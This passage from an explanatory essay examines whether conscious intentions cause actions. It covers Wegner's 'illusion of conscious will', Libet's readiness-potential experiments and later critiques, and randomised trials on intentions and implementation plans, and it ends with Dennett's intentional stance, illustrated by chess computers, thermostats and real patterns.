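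A lack of consistency can have a similar effect. People who hold a weight on a chain often feel that it swings by itself, although it usually swings in the way they expect. Moving the hand one way pushes the weight the other way, so they lose track of what their hand contributes. In alien hand syndrome, which can follow brain damage, the loss is more dramatic. One patient's left hand grasped at nearby objects, picked at her clothes and gripped her throat in her sleep, so she tied the arm up at night. She never denied that the hand was hers, but she talked about it as though it acted on its own.

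### A hex and a card trick

In *Everyday magical powers* (2006), Emily Pronin and colleagues tested whether thoughts could make people feel responsible for events they couldn't have caused. Participants who put a voodoo hex on someone were more likely to believe they had harmed their victim if the experimenters had first led them to think evil thoughts about that person. Spectators who imagined a basketball player's shots going in were more likely to believe they had contributed to his success.

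Onlookers who knew what the spectators had imagined also gave them some of the credit. This fits the idea that people judge their own influence the way they judge anyone else's. It also suggests that the study measured a belief about influence more than a feeling of acting, since an onlooker can't feel what a spectator feels.

A card trick can make someone misjudge the effects of an act he really does perform. In *The apparent action causation*, Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) studied the Criss-Cross force, which magicians use to give a spectator a card that the magician chose in advance. The card starts on top of the deck. The spectator cuts the deck anywhere and puts the top half on the table. The magician lays the bottom half across it, distracts the spectator by asking for his name, then lifts off the upper pile and tells him to take the card he cut to. But the card on top of the lower pile is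 the original top card of the deck, so he would have got the same card wherever he cut.

Sixty people took part in the first experiment. Half received the forced card. For the other half, the experimenter stacked the piles the other way round, so they received the card they had really cut to. Only two of the 30 people in the forced group worked out what had happened. Across both groups, people rated their control over the card at 46.8 out of 100 on average, and the ratings provided moderate evidence that the groups felt the same amount of control.

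The similarity is less surprising given that even those who received the card they had cut to couldn't see it when they cut. They had caused the outcome, but hadn't intended to get, say, the seven of hearts rather than any other card. The forced group had neither caused nor intended their outcome, but they couldn't have known this from how cutting felt.

Wegner once made a similar mistake. He stood at a video game in a toy shop, moving the joystick and watching a monkey jump over barrels, until he realised that the machine was only running a demonstration. He took this as an example of thinking he was doing something when he wasn't. Timothy O'Connor and Walter, whose criticisms Reimer describes, replied that Wegner was doing something, namely moving the joystick, and was wrong only about what the joystick did.

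### From a mistaken feeling to an illusion

Wegner and Wheatley claim that a feeling of will isn't conclusive evidence that a thought caused an act. They also make the much stronger claim that the real causes of our acts are unconscious, and that what we call intentions are "just previews of what we may do". Wegner's later book, *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), made the stronger claim famous.

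The I Spy experiment gives some support to the weaker claim, because students felt to some degree that they had meant stops that the confederate was forcing. It doesn't support the stronger one, because the experimenters changed what students were thinking about and measured only how the feeling changed. They would have had to change what students intended, and measure the effect on their hand movements, to find out whether intentions move hands. Comparing the distances of the unforced stops doesn't test this either, because someone who hears "swan" and thinks of a swan hasn't decided to stop there.

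People sometimes feel that they willed a movement they didn't make, and sometimes make a movement without feeling that they willed it. Nahmias argues that their intentions may still cause most of their movements, just as oranges usually cause people to see oranges even though a hologram can produce the same experience.

How much an exception matters also depends on how often it occurs. Suppose a woman's hand moves 1,000 times, and somebody else moves it on 10 of those occasions. Suppose also that she feels she willed the movement on all 10 of them and on 950 of the other 990. When she has the feeling, she is right about who moved her hand 950 times out of 960, or 99% of the time, even though the feeling misleads her every time somebody else moves it. An experimenter who studied only those 10 movements would think the feeling was worthless. (This calculation concerns only whether she moved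 the hand, not whether her conscious willing helped to move it.)

Wegner answered objections of this kind in 2004. He argued that a single exception can disprove a general belief, as it would if the earth, believed to orbit the sun, once briefly orbited something else. If the feeling of will were a direct perception of the cause of an act, it would always be correct. Treating the feeling as genuine for some acts but not others would require a separate mental system for each kind of act and a third to choose between them. He thought it simpler to suppose that one system produces acts and a separate one estimates who produced them.

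The reply succeeds against the view that the feeling can't be wrong, but few of Wegner's critics hold that view. A car's fuel gauge sometimes sticks, but we don't need a second gauge to explain why it is usually right, because a single mechanism can respond to the fuel and still sometimes fail. Wegner says the estimating system is right much of the time, which is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that the feeling is never correct, unless "correct" means that it directly reveals the cause.

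Nahmias considers two other things "illusion" could mean. The first, for which he refers to the philosopher Tim Bayne's reading of Wegner, is that people wrongly feel that a soul-like self, separate from any mechanism, directly moves their bodies. Such a feeling would probably be illusory, but Nahmias doubts that acting feels like that, and Wegner's experiments wouldn't be the right evidence against such a self. The second is that the feeling is an illusion because we don't perceive the complicated processes that produce our acts. Nahmias says this makes our experience incomplete, not illusory. Craig similarly objected to Hume that someone can feel a power without knowing how it works.

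Nahmias argues that the stronger claim could be true only if the brain processes that form conscious intentions had no influence on those that move the body. He thinks this is possible but unlikely, because the brain is so densely interconnected. According to Reimer, the philosopher Markus Schlosser goes further and argues that there is plenty of evidence that the processes underlying an intention help to cause the act.

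Even if the thought just before an act has no effect, an earlier one might. Nahmias uses Alfred Mele's distinction between proximal intentions, which are to do something now, and distal intentions, which are to do something later. When the man at the party gets up to leave, his thoughts at that moment may contribute nothing, but his earlier decision to go at eleven may have led him to check the time of the last train. I Spy concerns thoughts that come at most 30 seconds before a movement, so it has little bearing on this kind of planning. Earlier, when critics raised a similar distinction, Wegner replied that his argument didn't depend on timing. He thought a feeling of will was always a reconstruction, even if it came long before the act.

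In the same reply, he said that thoughts can cause actions and that he had never claimed otherwise. He distinguished the actual influence of conscious thoughts on behaviour, which scientists have to establish by experiment, from the feeling of that influence. He compared the feeling to a ship's compass, which the pilot consults but which doesn't steer the ship. On this more modest view, the feeling can still affect what someone does next, as when a man who feels that he meant to hurt a friend goes back to apologise. Nahmias largely accepts that introspection is a poor way to discover the causes of behaviour, but he objects to calling the feeling an illusion on that ground.

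Wegner and Wheatley describe conscious will as part of taking an "intentional stance" towards oneself. This is Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, someone who explains her own act by an intention is doing much the same as an onlooker who explains it. She usually has better information, because she knows what she was thinking a moment earlier. But suppose Larry thought about both a haircut and a cream soda before going to the barber. Both thoughts matched the trip, so he can't tell from the feeling of having meant to go which one caused it.

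## Libet's finger movements and experiments that change intentions

If a person can't tell from the feeling of willing which of her thoughts caused an act, the timing of those thoughts might rule some of them out, because a thought that comes after the brain has started a movement can't have started it. In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke reported that when people move at a moment of their own choosing, a slow change in voltage at the scalp can begin a second or more beforehand. Neuroscientists call this change the readiness potential. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, asked whether people also decide to move that early.

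Libet's results come mainly from five college students. Each student reclined in a chair and looked at the centre of a small round screen about two metres away. A spot of light circled the edge of the screen once every 2.56 seconds, like the second hand of a fast clock. The dial had 60 "seconds", each lasting about 43 milliseconds (ms). The student waited for one full turn and then flicked the fingers or wrist of her right hand whenever she felt like it. In most sessions she was also told to let the urge "appear on its own at any time without any preplanning". Afterwards she reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move.

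Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active, and electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity. A single readiness potential is hard to pick out from other brain activity, so Libet and colleagues lined up the scalp recordings from 40 movements at the moment the muscle became active and averaged them.

They also ran two kinds of check. In some series the students reported when they became aware of actually moving. In others they kept still, and the experimenters gave the back of the hand a weak electric pulse at unpredictable times. Since the experimenters knew when each pulse had come, they could see how accurately the students used the clock. The averages were as follows:

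| Event | Average time |
| --- | --- |
| Readiness potential begins, series with some planned acts | 1,025 ms before muscle activity |
| Readiness potential begins, most series with only spontaneous acts | 535 ms before |
| Readiness potential begins, five other series with only spontaneous acts | 270 ms before |
| Student reports wanting to move | 204 ms before |
| Student reports actually moving | 86 ms before |
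| Student reports feeling the pulse | 47 ms before the pulse |

In the 20 series in the second row, the build-up began an average of 343 ms before the reported wanting. In the five series in the third row, the gap was only 87 ms, though measuring the onset differently raised it to 334 ms. The averaged build-up started before the average reported wanting in all 37 series.

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain begins initiating, or at least preparing, a spontaneous act before the person is aware of any decision. They thought the person might still be able to consciously stop the movement, because awareness of wanting to move came 150 to 200 ms before the muscle became active, and students reported urges that they had suppressed. They also said that their evidence did not exclude conscious control of acts that people deliberate about.

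### From timing to causes

Mele, in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* (2018), examines how sceptics about free will have used these results. A version of the argument that concerns only the causes of our acts has four premises:

1. The readiness potential reflects the process that starts the movement.
2. This process begins before the person is aware of intending to move.
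3. If a process that starts the movement begins before the conscious intention, then the conscious intention does not cause the movement.
4. Other acts start in the same way as these finger movements.

It would follow that conscious intentions don't cause our acts. Libet came close to the third premise when he wrote that if the process is initiated unconsciously, "then conscious free will is not doing it". He also suggested that his findings might apply to all consciously intended acts, a much stronger claim than the one in the 1983 paper.

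The third premise fails regardless of the clock readings. The build-up may lead to the movement by producing an intention to move, just as restlessness can get a man out of his chair by making him want to stand up. *Volition and the Brain*, a 2018 review, describes Libet as reasoning from the principle that causes must precede effects. But the students placed their wanting to move about 200 ms before their muscles became active, so the wanting could still have caused the movement. The principle only rules out the wanting as a cause of the start of the build-up.

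Mele has also asked how long an intention to move at once takes to reach the muscles. When people watch a clock like Libet's and move as soon as they hear a signal, they take about 230 ms, including the time needed to hear the signal. If the brain had already decided 535 ms before the movement, it is hard to see why the students took so long to move. The early part of the build-up could be an urge, or something that makes a decision more likely, with the decision coming later.

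The students had also made a conscious decision well before any of this, when they agreed to flick a finger some time after the spot's first turn. *The performance of mind*, a 2026 review, argues that only their awareness of the exact moment came late. A man who decides to get out of a cold swimming pool "in a minute" may not have consciously chosen the second at which he started climbing the ladder. But he would still be in the water if he had decided to swim another ten lengths.

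### Can people say when they decided?

The second premise depends on reports that nobody can check directly. The students placed their movements 86 ms before their muscles became active, and the pulse 47 ms before it came. Libet and colleagues treated the error in timing the pulse as a measure of each student's bias. Subtracting it moves the average time of wanting to move from about 200 to about 150 ms before the movement, which widens the gap between the start of brain activity and the wish to move.

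But a correction based on a pulse might not suit an urge, because a pulse has a definite beginning and an urge may not. Three of the five students said a few of their movements had surprised them, because they had noticed no urge beforehand. William Banks and Eve Isham found in 2009 that a beep shortly after a button press made people report a later decision, and the later the beep, the later the reported decision. People seem to work out when they decided partly from what happens afterwards.

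Braun, Wessler and Friese (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments*, describe another difficulty. In some later experiments, one group of participants reported when they moved in a first set of trials, and when they intended to move in a second. Like Libet's students, they placed the intention earlier than the movement. Participants who did the intention trials first gave about the same time for both. Perhaps people who have just spent many trials timing a movement assume that an intention must come earlier.

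Libet's own theory of perception makes the reports harder to interpret. *Decoding time from space*, a 2026 review of clock methods, recounts his view that people become conscious of a touch about half a second after the brain detects it, but experience it as happening at the moment of contact. If the same were true of intentions, the students might have become aware of wanting to move only after they had moved. That would support the sceptic and leave no time for a conscious veto.

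Braun and colleagues combined 43 studies with 804 participants. On average, people reported intending to move 122 ms before the movement began and becoming aware of the movement 13 ms after it began. The build-up, or other brain activity the experimenters recorded, began 479 ms before the reported intention, with a 95% confidence interval from 344 to 614 ms. So the order Libet found holds up fairly well, but only six of the studies, with 53 participants in total, measured the gap between brain activity and reported intention. Correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished reduced the gap to 422 ms.

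Errors of 50 or 100 ms in reading a clock wouldn't close a gap of that size. The choice of brain signal and the method of finding its start matter more. Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller reported in 2002 that people's conscious intention came before the lateralised readiness potential, which reflects preparation to move a particular hand. *Lost in time* (2015) describes a replication in which one method of finding the start of the ordinary readiness potential reversed the order for one participant.

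Averaging also causes a problem, because if the build-up starts a second before some movements and a fifth of a second before others, the average starts to rise when the earliest ones do. Libet and colleagues anticipated this and checked 36 series for single reports of wanting to move that came before the start of the averaged build-up. They found none in 26 series and only one to three in another eight. This is a good reply to the objection that a few unusual trials distorted the average. But it can't show how each report compared with the build-up before that movement, because Libet had no usable recordings of single build-ups.

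More recent experiments have tried to avoid asking people to remember a moment. Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, had participants type words and interrupted them at irregular times to ask what they were conscious of. In two experiments with 51 people, conscious intention emerged more than a second in advance. This suggests that Libet's 200 ms isn't a general fact about how late intentions become conscious, though choosing and typing a word is too different from flicking a finger for the new figure to simply replace his. However, *Probing for intentions* (2025) found that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. That counts against the idea that the students were conscious of their intention all along and only reported it late.

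### A build-up made by averaging

The first premise takes the build-up to be the start of the act. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, instead explain the build-up by supposing that the brain's activity rises and falls at random, and that a person who is free to move at any time moves when this activity happens to cross a threshold.

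If *x* is the level of activity, the model is roughly

change in *x* per second = push − leak × *x* + noise

The push is weak and comes from the instruction to move sooner or later. The leak drains activity faster when the level is higher. Suppose the push is 1, the leak is 0.5 times the level, and the threshold is 3. Without noise, the level would settle at 2, where 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, and the person would never move. With noise, the level fluctuates around 2 and occasionally reaches 3, at which point the person moves.

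An even simpler model shows why this produces a build-up in the average. A counter starts at 0, goes up by 1 each time a fair coin lands heads, and goes down by 1 each time it lands tails. A person moves when the counter first reaches 3. It must have been at 2 one toss earlier and at 1 two tosses earlier, because the only other possibility is 3, which it hadn't yet reached. So if we line up a thousand movements and look back from each, the counter always climbs from 1 to 2 to 3, even though the coin was fair and nothing happened two tosses earlier to start the climb.

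Libet and colleagues had considered a model of this kind in 1983. They argued that the random process would have to become biased when the average build-up began, so something would still have started the act at that point. The coin example shows that they were mistaken, because the apparent bias comes from selecting only the stretches of tosses that end in a movement.

On this model, the decision to move now is the crossing of the threshold, which happens shortly before the movement and perhaps at about the time people report it. The start of the build-up isn't a decision. The model doesn't show that the crossing is conscious, or that a conscious intention helps to cause it. It only removes a reason for thinking that the brain had decided half a second earlier.

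If the activity drifts up and down all the time, an unexpected interruption will sometimes come when it is close to the threshold. Schurger and colleagues predicted that people who had to respond to the interruption would then do so quickly, and that these fast responses would follow a build-up that began before the interruption. They tested this and found that build-up. It can't have been preparation for the response, because the participants didn't know when the interruption would come. A later version of the model, in Schurger's *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (2018), uses noise in which each moment resembles the one before, as it does in real brains.

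Some researchers interpret the signal differently. *Effects of Incremental Mechanical Load on Readiness Potential Amplitude During Voluntary Movement*, from January 2026, reports that the readiness potential was larger when 28 participants bent their elbows, at their own pace, against heavier loads. This suggests that at least part of it is preparation for a particular movement. Researchers who recorded from individual neurons in 12 people could also predict an impending decision with more than 80% accuracy 700 ms before the reported time, so averaging can't fully explain the signal. An accumulator also allows some prediction, since a level that is already high is more likely to cross the threshold soon. Random activity may influence when people move, while other activity may prepare how they move.

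Whichever account is right, the readiness potential is itself only a correlate of the act, and researchers normally look for it only when they already know that an act has occurred. Suppose that similar build-ups occur 400 times in an hour and that the person moves after 40 of them. Someone who examines only the recordings before movements will find a build-up every time, although no movement follows nine out of ten build-ups. Libet also did not change the readiness potential to see whether the movement would change. Sceptics hold the willing, which also regularly precedes the movement, to a stricter standard than the brain signal.

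A third factor might also influence both the signal and the timing of the act. Breathing was one candidate, since earlier work suggested that people tend to start voluntary movements at a certain point in the breath. In *No evidence for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase*, Jeay-Bizot, Chishti and colleagues (2026) found no sign that the readiness potential varies with natural breathing. This removes breathing as a possible common cause, but there are many others.

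### Choosing a charity

Libet wanted acts without any larger meaning, so that nothing outside the students would prompt them. This makes it hard to extend his results to acts that people have reasons for. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared the two kinds of act directly. Eighteen participants saw the names of two charities at a time and pressed a key with the left or right hand. In some blocks, they chose which charity should receive $1,000. In others, each charity received $500 whichever key they pressed. They were told to respond as soon as they had decided.

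When the money depended on their choice, participants took 2.33 seconds on average and chose in line with their earlier ratings of the charities 91% of the time. When it didn't, they took 0.99 seconds and matched their ratings 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

A clear readiness potential came before the arbitrary key presses but not before the ones that mattered. Maoz and colleagues found a significant build-up in 14 of the 18 participants before arbitrary choices and in 5 before deliberate ones. The slower pace of the deliberate choices doesn't seem to explain this, because the difference remained when they compared only the faster half of the participants on deliberate choices with the slower half on arbitrary ones.

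One would expect this from the accumulator. If nothing favours left over right, random activity can determine the choice, but someone who much prefers a hospital to an opera house will choose the hospital regardless of the noise. The evidence that deliberate choices had no build-up at all is weaker than the evidence that the two kinds of choice differed. It was inconclusive in the original analysis and became moderate when the researchers measured the signal against a period closer to the key press. Even if there was no build-up, some other unconscious process could have chosen the charity. The experiment undermines generalising from finger movements to decisions made for reasons, but it doesn't show that conscious thought makes those decisions.

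### Producing an intention with an electrode

In all these experiments the researchers left people's intentions alone and measured what went with them.

In 2009, Michel Desmurget and colleagues came close to changing an intention directly in seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. When they stimulated the right inferior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, the patients felt a strong intention and desire to move the left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the same region on the left made them intend to move their lips and talk. A 76-year-old man, asked whether he had moved, said no, but that he'd had "a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth", Discover reported. When the surgeons raised the current, patients believed they had moved, although electrodes on their muscles recorded no activity.

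Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, had the opposite effect. The patients' mouths and limbs moved, and they firmly denied it.

In the opening example of 100 occasions, making the agent will the act raised its frequency to 90% if willing caused the act. When the surgeons stimulated the parietal cortex, they produced something like willing, but no movement followed. If the stimulation were a perfect intervention on intentions, this result would be strong evidence that intentions don't move the body.

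The man's desire to roll his tongue probably wasn't an intention, because an intention settles what to do and a desire may not. Libet's students also had urges they didn't act on. The man had no reason to roll his tongue during an operation. The electrode may also have produced the feeling of an intention without the state that usually comes with it, just as pressing on a closed eye produces a flash without any light. Desmurget thought the stronger current might have triggered the brain's simulation of how a movement would unfold. On that view, the patients felt the movement their brains were predicting.

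The site of stimulation also matters. The British Psychological Society's report of the study mentions earlier work in which stimulating the supplementary motor cortex, a frontal area involved in planning movements, also produced an urge to move. In some of those patients, a stronger current at the same place produced the movement itself. The brain activity behind the urge may well lie on the pathway to the muscles in that area, or at least close to it.

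The premotor result shows that a limb can move without a felt intention if an electrode starts the process further along. Intentions could still cause ordinary movements, just as an engine turns a car's wheels on the road even though a mechanic can turn them by hand. To show that intentions have no effect on movement, the surgeons would have needed to suppress a patient's intention to wave, leave everything else unchanged, and find that she waved anyway.

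### Changing intentions by random assignment

Psychologists can't switch off a single intention, but they can make some people intend something more strongly than others and track both groups' behaviour over the following weeks. People's intentions had long seemed to predict their behaviour well, with an average correlation of 0.53 (McDermott, 2016). But most of the studies behind such figures only observed people, so a third factor such as free time could have produced both the intention and the behaviour.

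Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments that had randomly assigned people to a treatment or a control group, significantly strengthened the treatment group's intentions, and then measured behaviour. The treatments changed intentions by *d* = 0.66 and behaviour by *d* = 0.36, where *d* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group and did more of the behaviour than about 64%. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

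Prestwich (2015) concludes that intentions do influence behaviour, but that people have less intentional control than the correlations had suggested. This comparison may understate the influence of intentions a little. With a correlation of 0.53, a person whose intention is one standard deviation stronger does, on average, 0.53 standard deviations more of the behaviour. If that relationship were linear and entirely causal, strengthening intentions by 0.66 standard deviations should change behaviour by 0.53 × 0.66, or about 0.35. The experiments found 0.36, though the match may be partly luck, because the two figures come from different collections of studies. McDermott also points to a later meta-analysis on physical activity, by Ryan Rhodes and Lisa Dickau, which found a much weaker effect on behaviour.

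In another group of trials, researchers add a plan without changing the goal. Someone who intends to exercise more might be asked to decide, "If it is Tuesday and I have finished work, then I will go straight to the pool." The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls this an implementation intention. It specifies when, where and how a person will act, whereas a goal intention specifies only what she wants to achieve. As Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain, an if-then plan links a cue strongly to a response, so that the chosen situation controls the start of the act.

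In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* and found an average effect of *d* = 0.65 on reaching the goal. Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer published an analysis of 642 tests in 2024 and found smaller effects. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation intentions* gives the average as 0.36 overall, which includes effects on thoughts and feelings, and 0.27 for behaviour. Small studies that find nothing often go unpublished, and one correction for this reduced the overall figure to 0.15 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.22). So plans do seem to help, but perhaps much less than the early trials suggested.

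### Mele's argument and the other path

Mele cites trials of if-then plans as evidence against the view, which he attributes to Wegner, that conscious intentions are never among the causes of the acts they are about. (Wegner said that he had never denied that thoughts can cause actions.) In one trial, people going through withdrawal from drugs had to write a short CV by five o'clock. Ten of them planned when and where they would write it, and another ten planned when and where they would have lunch. Eight of the first group wrote the CV, and none of the second group did.

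Both groups had the same task, and participants were randomly assigned which plan to make. Mele argues that the best explanation of the difference is that consciously deciding when and where to write the CV helped cause participants to write it. He needs only a few good cases like this to answer the claim that conscious intentions never have such effects.

However, the researchers randomised the treatment, not the intention. Suppose that 100 people receive a leaflet about exercise and another 100 do not. Without the leaflet, 50 people intend to exercise and 30 exercise. With it, 75 intend to and 45 do, so the leaflet has produced 25 extra intentions and 15 extra exercisers. If it affects exercise only through intention, each extra intention produced an average of 15/25 = 0.6 extra exercisers. But the leaflet may also have contained a map to a free swimming pool, which may have persuaded people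 to swim who had always vaguely meant to. The counts would be the same if the map accounted for 10 of the 15 extra exercisers, in which case each extra intention produced an average of only 0.2, or if it accounted for all 15, in which case the extra intentions had no effect.

A placebo violates this condition on interventions in a drug trial, and treatments that strengthen intentions may violate it too. Many of them work by changing people's attitudes, their sense of what others expect, or their confidence that they can succeed. In *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, Sheeran, Maki and colleagues analysed 193 randomised tests of such changes. They note that theories of health behaviour treat all three as important determinants of both intentions and behaviour. A woman who becomes more confident might swim for longer even if her intention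 to swim is no stronger.

If-then plans are less open to this objection, because researchers can give the control group nearly everything except the relevant plan. The people who planned their lunch got as much practice in planning and as much attention from the experimenters as those who planned when to write a CV. A critic could still say that the CV plan works as a reminder, so that the chosen hour brings the CV to mind and no intention guides what happens next.

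The 2024 analysis gives some reason to doubt this. Plans had larger effects when people were highly motivated to reach the goal. A bare link between a time and a task should remind everyone, but a reminder helps mainly people who already intend to do the task. The effects were also larger when the plan had an if-then form, which ties the act to a particular occasion. Neither result comes from assigning people to be motivated or not, so they can't exclude other explanations. Even if a plan works partly as a reminder, the person set that reminder for herself because she intended to act.

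None of these trials separates a conscious intention from the brain state that underlies it. Mele allows that the brain state may be what causes the behaviour. A sceptic could add that an unconscious plan with the same content would have had the same effect. But the experimenters produced the plan by getting people to think about it consciously, and nobody has shown that they could have produced it another way.

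The trials are also compatible with much of what Libet found, since a plan made hours earlier can lead to an act even if conscious thoughts in the half-second before the act have no effect on it.

A trial still gives only an average effect, so it can't show which of the people who exercised after reading the leaflet would have done so anyway. With the CVs we can be more confident about individuals, because nobody without the relevant plan wrote one. But each group had only ten people, so one or two of the eight who wrote a CV might have done so without the plan.

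## Dennett's chess computer and thermostat: the intentional stance

In the trials of if-then plans, the psychologists knew roughly what people intended because they had asked people to make the plans. Someone who plays chess against a computer sees only its moves and may doubt that it intends anything. He can still often predict what it will do by supposing that it wants to win. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described this as one of three "stances" for predicting a system.

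From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature, as a cook does when she expects a pot left on the stove to burn. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent and expect it to do whatever its beliefs and desires give it reason to do.

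### One move, three predictions

Suppose the computer's king stands on the edge row of the board behind its pawns, with only a rook to guard the row. The human player leaves an unprotected knight where the rook could take it. If the rook takes it, the human's rook can move to the edge row and give checkmate. Will the computer take the knight?

To predict the chess computer's next move from the physical stance, an engineer would need to know the state of every circuit and trace the electrical effects of the human's last key press through the machine until it displayed a move. Dennett calls this a pointless and herculean labour, but it would work in principle.

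To answer from the design stance, she needs the program. A simple one might list every legal move and every reply to it, and score the resulting positions, with +3 for winning a knight and −1,000 for being checkmated. It gives each move the score of the reply that is worst for the computer, and plays the move with the highest score. Taking the knight scores about −1,000, because the human can reply with checkmate. Moving a pawn to give the king a way out scores 0 if no reply does any damage. So the computer will move the pawn. But if each side has about 30 legal moves, working this out by hand means checking 30 × 30 = 900 positions, or 810,000 if the program looks four turns ahead instead of two.

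From the intentional stance, the player reasons that the computer wants to avoid checkmate and knows where the pieces are, so it won't take the knight. He needs to understand chess, but not electronics or programming.

A player who assumes a rational opponent could be wrong. If the program looked only one turn ahead, it would count +3 for the knight, take it, and be checkmated. Someone who had read the program would predict the blunder, but the player wouldn't, at least until he had seen a few such blunders and lowered his estimate of the program's skill. If a damaged chip made the screen show a pawn move whatever the program had calculated, we could predict that only from the physical stance.

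Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A human opponent who refused to treat such a machine as rational would have to "accept its checkmates". The opponent, the programmer and the repairman can each take a different stance towards the same machine without contradicting one another. A weak player often can't work out the best move, so he can't predict exactly what a strong program will do, but he can be fairly sure that it won't give away its queen. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) estimated that the intentional stance can usually rule out about ninety per cent of the legal moves.

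### What it ought to believe and want

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the method in four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

The main rule for attributing beliefs is to credit the system with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. We normally assume that a man in a room knows where the door is, but not that he knows the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, although he could easily count them. False beliefs need a special explanation, made up mostly of true beliefs. If a man believes there is a snake on the next barstool, we suppose that he seems to see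 one, that he really is in a bar, and that the stool is a yard away.

We start by attributing desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then add desires for whatever the system believes will help it get them. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go to the cheese, even if we know nothing about its training. With people, speech lets us attribute much more specific desires. Nobody would guess that a diner wanted a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy unless he asked for them. But Dennett warns that words can make a desire look more exact than it was. He imagines a waiter who responds to an order for baked beans by asking how many the customer wants.

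We also start by assuming perfect rationality, and lower our expectations when the system disappoints us. The woman who wants clean teeth but puts off the dentist for years is a good reason to do so. (Researchers have since given the method a statistical form, which allows for such lapses, and have tried it on language models.)

### Lecterns, sunrises and thermostats

If we are free to choose the beliefs and desires, we can explain anything this way. Dennett considers the lectern in a lecture hall. Suppose it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would then keep still, and it does. But we already knew it would keep still, and chose the belief and desire to fit.

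The same is true of the sun. If we say that it wants to rise, we can predict that it will rise tomorrow, which everyone expects anyway. To predict that it will rise at 6.42, we have to say that it wants to rise at 6.42, and we can only get that time from an almanac or from astronomy. The desire adds nothing to the prediction. Nietzsche's man at sunrise credits himself with a will that does nothing to bring up the sun, and crediting the sun with a will would be no better.

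Lightning is a slightly better candidate for the intentional stance. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking the second best. He said one could protect an underground pump by giving the lightning a more obvious path. This was useful advice for someone who didn't know the physics, though it covers only one kind of behaviour.

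We can say of a thermostat that it believes the room is too cold, wants it to be warmer and turns on the boiler for that reason. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett asks what this adds to a mechanical account. An animal seeks food in many different ways in response to many different sights and smells. Bennett doubts that any single physiological explanation covers all of these movements and nothing else, but the explanation "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" does. A simple thermostat's behaviour has no such variety to unify, because the same piece of metal bends in the same way every time it closes the switch.

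Dennett admits that a thermostat hardly has the concept of heat. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to a different sensor. But suppose we give it eyes to see whether people are shivering, ears to hear their complaints, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. Suppose it also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable supplier. It is now much harder to find another job this machine could do without major changes, and much more natural to say its inner states are about the temperature of this room. He thinks real belief does not suddenly begin at any point along the way.

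Dennett holds that any system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. A lectern fails this test because we learn nothing new by taking the stance towards it. A thermostat barely passes, and a person passes easily.

On Dennett's view, whether something has a mind seems to depend on who is watching. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who would find us as simple as engineers find thermostats. They could predict every movement on Wall Street from the positions of particles, without attributing beliefs to anyone. Would we have no beliefs from their point of view?

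Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something. They might predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move as he orders 500 shares in General Motors, but they may not realise that he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or that another broker could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter.

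He then imagines a human and a Martian competing to predict what will happen after a telephone call. Mrs Gardner answers the phone and says, "Oh, hello dear. You're coming home early?" From the rest of what she says, the human learns that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner and will buy some wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate, among much else, that the car will brake at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. To a Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires, the human's success would look like magic.

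### What makes a pattern real

The human listener has found a pattern in behaviour. But people also see patterns that aren't there, as astrologers do. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett adopts a test from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, by which a series of data contains a pattern if one can describe the series exactly in less space than it takes to list every item.

Dennett uses pictures made up of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of 90. As a rule, each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, which produces five black squares, but some of the dots are wrong. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. We can instead send the rule and a list of the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of the 900 dots, so if the rule takes 100 bits, a picture with nine wrong dots takes roughly 100 + 9 × 10 = 190 bits. If half the dots are wrong at random, the rule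 saves nothing, and the picture no longer has a pattern, even if the printer started from one.

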